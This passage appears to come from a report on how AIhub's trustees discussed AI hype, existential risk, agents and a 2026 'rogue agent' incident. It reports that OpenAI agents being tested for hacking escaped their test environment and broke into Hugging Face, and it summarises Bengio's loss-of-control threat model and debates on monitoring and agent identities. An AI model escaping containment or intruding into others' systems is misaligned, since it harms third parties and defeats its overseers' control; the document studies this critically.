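It would also be fairly easy to test what readers gain from the current approach. An experimenter could randomly assign readers to read a researcher's article, a reporter's article or a university press release about the same result, then ask them what the system can do. AIhub has reported no such experiment, and Thais, Wilson, and Gallagher and colleagues did not attempt one either.

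### Better journalism as an alternative

Another way to reduce hype is to help reporters do better. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried this in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They analysed more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and made a checklist of recurring faults. Four concern misleading comparisons between AI and humans, six concern inflated or false claims, two concern relying on people with an interest in the product, and six concern ignoring or playing down its limitations.

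Some of their examples support AIhub's case. In 2019 CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists. The study behind the story found that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert whom CNN quoted at the end of the article considered this the real message, and would presumably have put it first if they had written the piece.

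AIhub does less well on other parts of the checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan warned reporters not to treat the researchers who built a tool as neutral, because an article that quotes only them will probably be too optimistic. AIhub's usual interview has one researcher discussing her own work, with no outside comment. The coffee corners are better in this respect, since several academics can disagree with one another, often about systems that none of them built. Kapoor and Narayanan also warned against printing performance figures without explaining how they were calculated, and Saxena's figures came with no such explanation.

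Parts of the checklist are out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan advised against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, but some systems now do. They also looked for faults in a selection of articles, so their work can't show how common hype is in journalism or whether reporters produce more of it than researchers do. Their advice about sources is the most useful for AIhub, whose editors could add a short comment to each interview from a specialist who had no part in the research. The societies that back the site have thousands of members to ask.

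## How have AIhub's trustees discussed AI risk and rapid progress?

AIhub's trustees have mostly treated AI risk as a matter of fraud, careless engineering and distorted public debate. In 2023 they and their guests doubted that AI threatened human survival. By late 2026 they worried that companies were losing control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Most of their judgements about AI's abilities were reasonable at the time, but some went out of date within two or three years.

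### The coffee corner

The main evidence of the trustees' views is the coffee corner, a conversation in which one person asks a question and several academics answer. AIhub publishes an edited version under the speakers' names. Hauert led the conversations described here from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Smith opened those of November 2026. AIhub lists 24 coffee corners between February 2020 and August 2025, on subjects from the Olympics to conference reviewing, and only one title mentions AI risks. At least five more coffee corners followed in 2026.

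AIhub files the series under "opinions" and introduces each conversation as musings, so remarks by Hauert or Dietterich are personal views, not AIhub policy. AIhub uses the "opinions" label loosely, though, and also files interviews and podcasts there. In the November 2026 digest, Smith called the speakers "our trustees", though some were guests or AIhub staff.

### July 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

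In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known people in the field signed it.

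Six researchers discussed both documents in a coffee corner AIhub published that July. Hauert, Dietterich and Das are on the current board. The others were Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Anna Tahovská of the Czech Technical University and Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt.

Dietterich thought existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, was very hard to assess, and he called it a distraction from more immediate threats. He was alarmed by the use of AI for deception. Someone he knew had talked to a synthetic version of her daughter and believed for about an hour that kidnappers were holding her.

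Hauert said that many researchers shared this view, but that many leading researchers had signed the statement. She asked whether anyone present was really worried and said the group should hear that side too, but nobody argued for it. Von Stryk replied that the existential threat to humans is humans themselves, and that everything depends on how people use the technology. Kraus agreed. Tahovská said that people had also seen steam engines and electricity as existential threats.

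Das came closest to doubting the group's view. He did not put AI on the same scale as nuclear war, biotechnology or climate change, but he questioned himself when people he greatly respected said otherwise. He admitted he could not have anticipated how fast language technology would develop. He worried most that money and incentives were distorting the public debate.

Hauert was most concerned about the public debate. She said researchers had spent years explaining AI and showing how it could do good, and now the discussion was being reduced to a single existential threat. She feared that this would put newcomers off and undo efforts to bring a wider range of people into the field. She welcomed articles in the British press that urged readers to think about more immediate problems, and she wanted regulation flexible enough not to lock out new entrants.

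These remarks were consistent with her 2015 complaint about one-sided stories, but they concerned the effects of the warning, and a warning that discourages students can still be correct. She also gave no recruitment figures, so the harm she described was a plausible fear rather than something she had observed.

### The signatories' case

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the signatories, explained the worried side's reasoning in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the same period. He was concerned about AI systems that could act in the world without a person checking their actions, in ways that might be catastrophic. He called this loss of control an important case of existential risk and acknowledged that AI scientists disagreed profoundly about it.

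Bengio described two ways a dangerous autonomous AI system could arise. In the simpler one, somebody discovers how to build such a system and the method becomes widely available, so one person who wanted to kill large numbers of people could build it. In the other, nobody intends harm, but the system's behaviour doesn't match what its designers wanted, which researchers call the alignment problem. Meanwhile, competition rewards whoever builds the more powerful and autonomous system.

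Von Stryk's answer fits the first route well, since that route depends on a malicious user. It is a much weaker response to the second, where well-meaning people lose control of something they misunderstood. Tahovská's comparison has a similar gap, because a steam engine does not choose its next action. Bengio's argument shows how a catastrophe might happen, but not that one is probable. Dietterich's point about the difficulty of assessment therefore has some force, although a risk that is hard to estimate is not necessarily small.

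Dietterich also questioned the motives behind the two documents. He said both came from organisations funded mainly by donors worried about existential threats, and he compared the documents to politicians' fundraising letters. He repeated critics' suspicion that companies such as OpenAI might welcome regulation that kept competitors out. He described Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as "genuinely concerned", but said the others might be exploiting them.

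A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. Donors who fear a danger will pay for warnings about it whether or not it is real, so the funding is almost no evidence either way. It is a good reason to give less weight to a bare assertion and look for independent evidence, but it has no bearing on an argument that readers can examine for themselves, such as Bengio's. If motives counted against such arguments, they would also count against the trustees' arguments, because their profession benefits when the public thinks well of AI research.

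### October 2024: was the hype over?

By the autumn of 2024, newspaper journalists were asking whether generative AI, which produces text and images, was a bubble. Hauert asked Dietterich, Littman and Slavkovik the same question in another AIhub conversation.

Slavkovik thought the wave had passed in some areas and was only just arriving in others. Littman contrasted business, which needs a new story every quarter, with universities, which absorb ideas slowly. He saw a steady rise in serious research and argued that public funding should continue when companies lose interest. Dietterich said a research advance usually takes about 20 years to become a big commercial success, and that nobody yet knew what large language models would be useful for. He expected more money from biology and materials science than from language, and said the press was missing huge advances in simulating weather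 and molecules.

Hauert thought developers had gone too far in presenting language models as able to do everything. She thought robotics could correct this because a robot has to perform a particular task in a particular place. She ended by recommending AIhub itself, saying that expectations of the technology were inflated and that the site's role might be "grounding a little bit of that".

This is the clearest statement of how Hauert sees AIhub's job. It rests on the assumption that the public's usual mistake is to expect too much of AI. Investors were still interested in May 2026, when Hauert remarked in a conversation on AIhub on the "huge amounts of money" going into world models, which are AI systems that learn to represent their surroundings.

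### August 2025: agents old and new

In an August 2025 conversation that AIhub also published on Robohub, the trustees discussed agents, which companies had begun to build from language models. Researchers had studied software agents for decades, and much of the discussion was about how little of that work the newcomers had read. Kraus mentioned a recent paper that had reinvented a 1980 method for dividing tasks among agents. Littman described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop and a customer talked it into stocking tungsten cubes. He doubted that better language models alone would fix such poor decisions.

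Dietterich said that almost all the new "agentic" systems had no more autonomy than an ordinary computer program. Engineers had found that a single model lost track of long tasks, so they split the work into a chain of model calls.

Hauert was more hopeful. She said swarm engineers had learned how to get a group of robots to reach agreement, but the individual robots had understood little of the world around them. Language models could supply that understanding. She suggested using many narrow agents, each with a clear goal and each easier to check than one system that does everything. She called the idea "anti-AGI", after artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things a person can. Dietterich agreed that making each component narrow was almost the only hope of proving that a system works correctly.

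A story Das told in the same conversation shows the difficulty. Two online bookshops used bots to price the same biology textbook. One bot charged 10 per cent more than its rival, and the other charged 99 per cent of the highest price. Each time both bots acted, the price rose nearly 9 per cent (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089), and it eventually reached $17 million. Each bot was narrow, simple and easy to check, and did what its owner had asked.

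In their essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) argued generally that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough once agents start to collaborate. Hauert's field engineers the behaviour of whole groups, so she did not propose relying only on checks of the agents. But a swarm engineer normally designs all the robots. Nobody designed the two bookshops' bots as a group, and agents from competing companies will meet in much the same way.

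### November 2026: "rogue AI"

In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Smith asked Dechter, Dietterich, Hauert, Slavkovik and Hadi Hosseini of Penn State University about the term "rogue agents" and how worried people should be.

Dietterich, drawing a comparison to old computer viruses, told AIhub that AI systems might build programs that persist indefinitely. "We will lose control of those things," he said. Unlike a virus, he noted, an agent that depends on a large language model has to keep contacting it, so the model's operator can cut the agent off. To do that, the operator must know which agent is which, but agents currently carry only access keys, which work like passwords. Dietterich wanted every agent to have a cryptographic identity, a digital credential that is very hard to forge.

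He also blamed OpenAI for poor monitoring. He said decades of work on safety-critical systems had shown that no automation really runs alone, because people have to watch it and find its faults before they cause serious trouble. Waymo, the driverless-car company, had needed to hire human monitors. He predicted that consumers would dislike agents once they discovered how much supervision the agents needed.

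Dechter was puzzled that the hacking had continued through thousands of incidents. She said that anyone developing a biological product would withdraw it at the first sign of danger. Slavkovik thought the word "rogue" helped companies escape responsibility. She compared them to someone who brings an untrainable dog on a weak leash to a playground and, after it bites a child, complains that the dog is wild. Hosseini agreed that the blame belonged to a company that had not designed or tested its agents properly. He liked the idea of agent identities because they would show whom an agent works for.

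Hauert said that agents with a physical body, such as robots, have a different kind of impact, and that the way engineers built robots had long kept them limited.

Critics outside AIhub had also made Slavkovik's argument. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident. She thought talk of machines with intentions suited OpenAI because it excused the company and made its models look powerful.

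Yet people who want stricter control of AI also use the word "rogue". Bengio wrote of "rogue AIs" in 2023, and Krueger used the term in *Rogue AI is already here* in March 2026, before the attack. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* called the incident the clearest warning so far that AI was approaching catastrophically dangerous levels. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismissed the word as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but it still counted three major escapes from test environments and reported that increasingly worried researchers wanted AI development to slow down.

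When Dechter pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted responsibility, Slavkovik replied that nobody was blaming them. This was an exaggeration, given Khlaaf's criticism and the reaction of American lawmakers described in Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. Dietterich made the narrower claim that nobody was taking the companies to court "yet".

The November 2026 conversation gives no evidence that anyone had changed their mind about whether AI might cause human extinction, because nobody asked about it. Dietterich, who had earlier called that threat a distraction, did warn about lost control. But he had already named cybersecurity as a danger that deserved attention in 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face was a cybersecurity incident.

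The two questions are still connected, because Bengio's argument depends on AI systems acting without effective human supervision, and the incident showed that a leading company could let this happen. It did not show that such a failure would lead to extinction, which would require much more capable systems that nobody managed to stop.

### Is this fair and impartial?

Hauert and Dietterich founded AUAI to provide "fair and impartial" coverage, but the 2023 conversation falls short of that. The participants suggested several possible motives for signing the extinction statement but didn't explain the reasoning behind it. To her credit, Hauert noticed the imbalance and asked a question to try to correct it, but nobody in the group held the missing view, so AIhub needed to invite someone who had signed.

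The November 2026 group was narrow in a different way, because all five speakers were academics. They mostly criticised companies that had no representative there to respond. They also disagreed less about the risk itself than people elsewhere did.

In AIhub's defence, a coffee corner is openly a conversation among colleagues, and a site can be fair overall without balancing every opinion piece. AIhub also publishes interviews with people who work on AI safety. In *Cybersecurity, evolutionary game theory, and AI safety*, Smith (2026) interviewed Adeela Bashir, a doctoral researcher at Teesside University who studies how attackers and defenders adapt to one another. Bashir has shown that several AI assistants in a healthcare setting can work together to push a central AI decision-maker towards an unsafe recommendation. Scallan interviewed Amo Alonso about controlling language models, and in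 April 2026 AIhub ran an interview about using mathematical proof to test the safety of driverless cars.

These interviews show that AIhub covers safety. They don't fill the gap left in 2023, because they are about making particular systems safer, not about whether AI could end human life. Someone can work on safer systems and still reject that possibility, as Dietterich did. One interview with a signatory about why they signed would do more for impartiality than another ten on safe engineering.

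### Understating progress

Hauert wants AIhub to temper inflated expectations of AI, but readers can also expect too little. In July 2023 Kraus said that ChatGPT was "very bad at maths", which was true of that system, and a long way from developing innovative algorithms. She was not predicting that AI would stay bad at maths, and said in the same answer that she had learned "you can't predict anything" in the field. Forty months later, AIhub was reporting the largely AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

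In October 2024 Dietterich said it might take another nine or even 19 years to work out what language models were for, though he stressed that he didn't know. In August 2026 Biswas told AIhub that AI was "definitely changing how we write code". By that November Dietterich was describing software engineers who let AI do their programming and spent their time monitoring it. Programming may not be the decisive use he had in mind, but it is plainly a major one, and it arrived well before 2033, probably sooner than he expected.

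Slavkovik's 2024 remark is harder to judge because she did not say what she meant by reasoning. She was amazed by people's will to believe that computers could reason, and said that "it ain't over until it actually reasons". If she meant producing a long argument that holds up when every step is checked, AI has done that as of 2026. But a proof can't show whether AI understands the argument as a person would, which she may have meant instead.

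Dietterich said in 2023 that he was stunned not to have foreseen the problem of deepfakes, and Das said in 2025 that nobody in his research community had anticipated such powerful agents. These admissions show that experts can underestimate their own field, but they don't measure how often the group was wrong, because people remember their surprises.

Rules against overstatement do little to prevent understatement. Most of the trustees' tips on avoiding hype target claims that make research look better than it is, and a statement that AI can't do something will usually pass because it sounds modest. Researchers may also find it safer to be too cautious, since a broken promise attracts more ridicule than an advance nobody predicted. Even Smith's question about Hugging Face understated the incident by calling it an "attempted" hack.

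A negative claim about AI should specify the system, date and test, just as a positive one should, and it helps to say how the technology is changing. Biswas did this well in the November 2026 coffee corner on humanoid robots. He told AIhub that 55 humanoid teams had entered that year's RoboCup football competition, that the robots fell over less than before, and that they could now play an 11-a-side demonstration match. He also said clearly that a humanoid was still rarely the right machine for a job. Hauert, who prefers teams of specialised robots, agreed that humanoids were advancing the field.

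Readers of older conversations get less help in judging whether a claim is out of date. In June 2026, Kraus's remark about maths was still on AIhub, and its date was the only sign that it might no longer be true.
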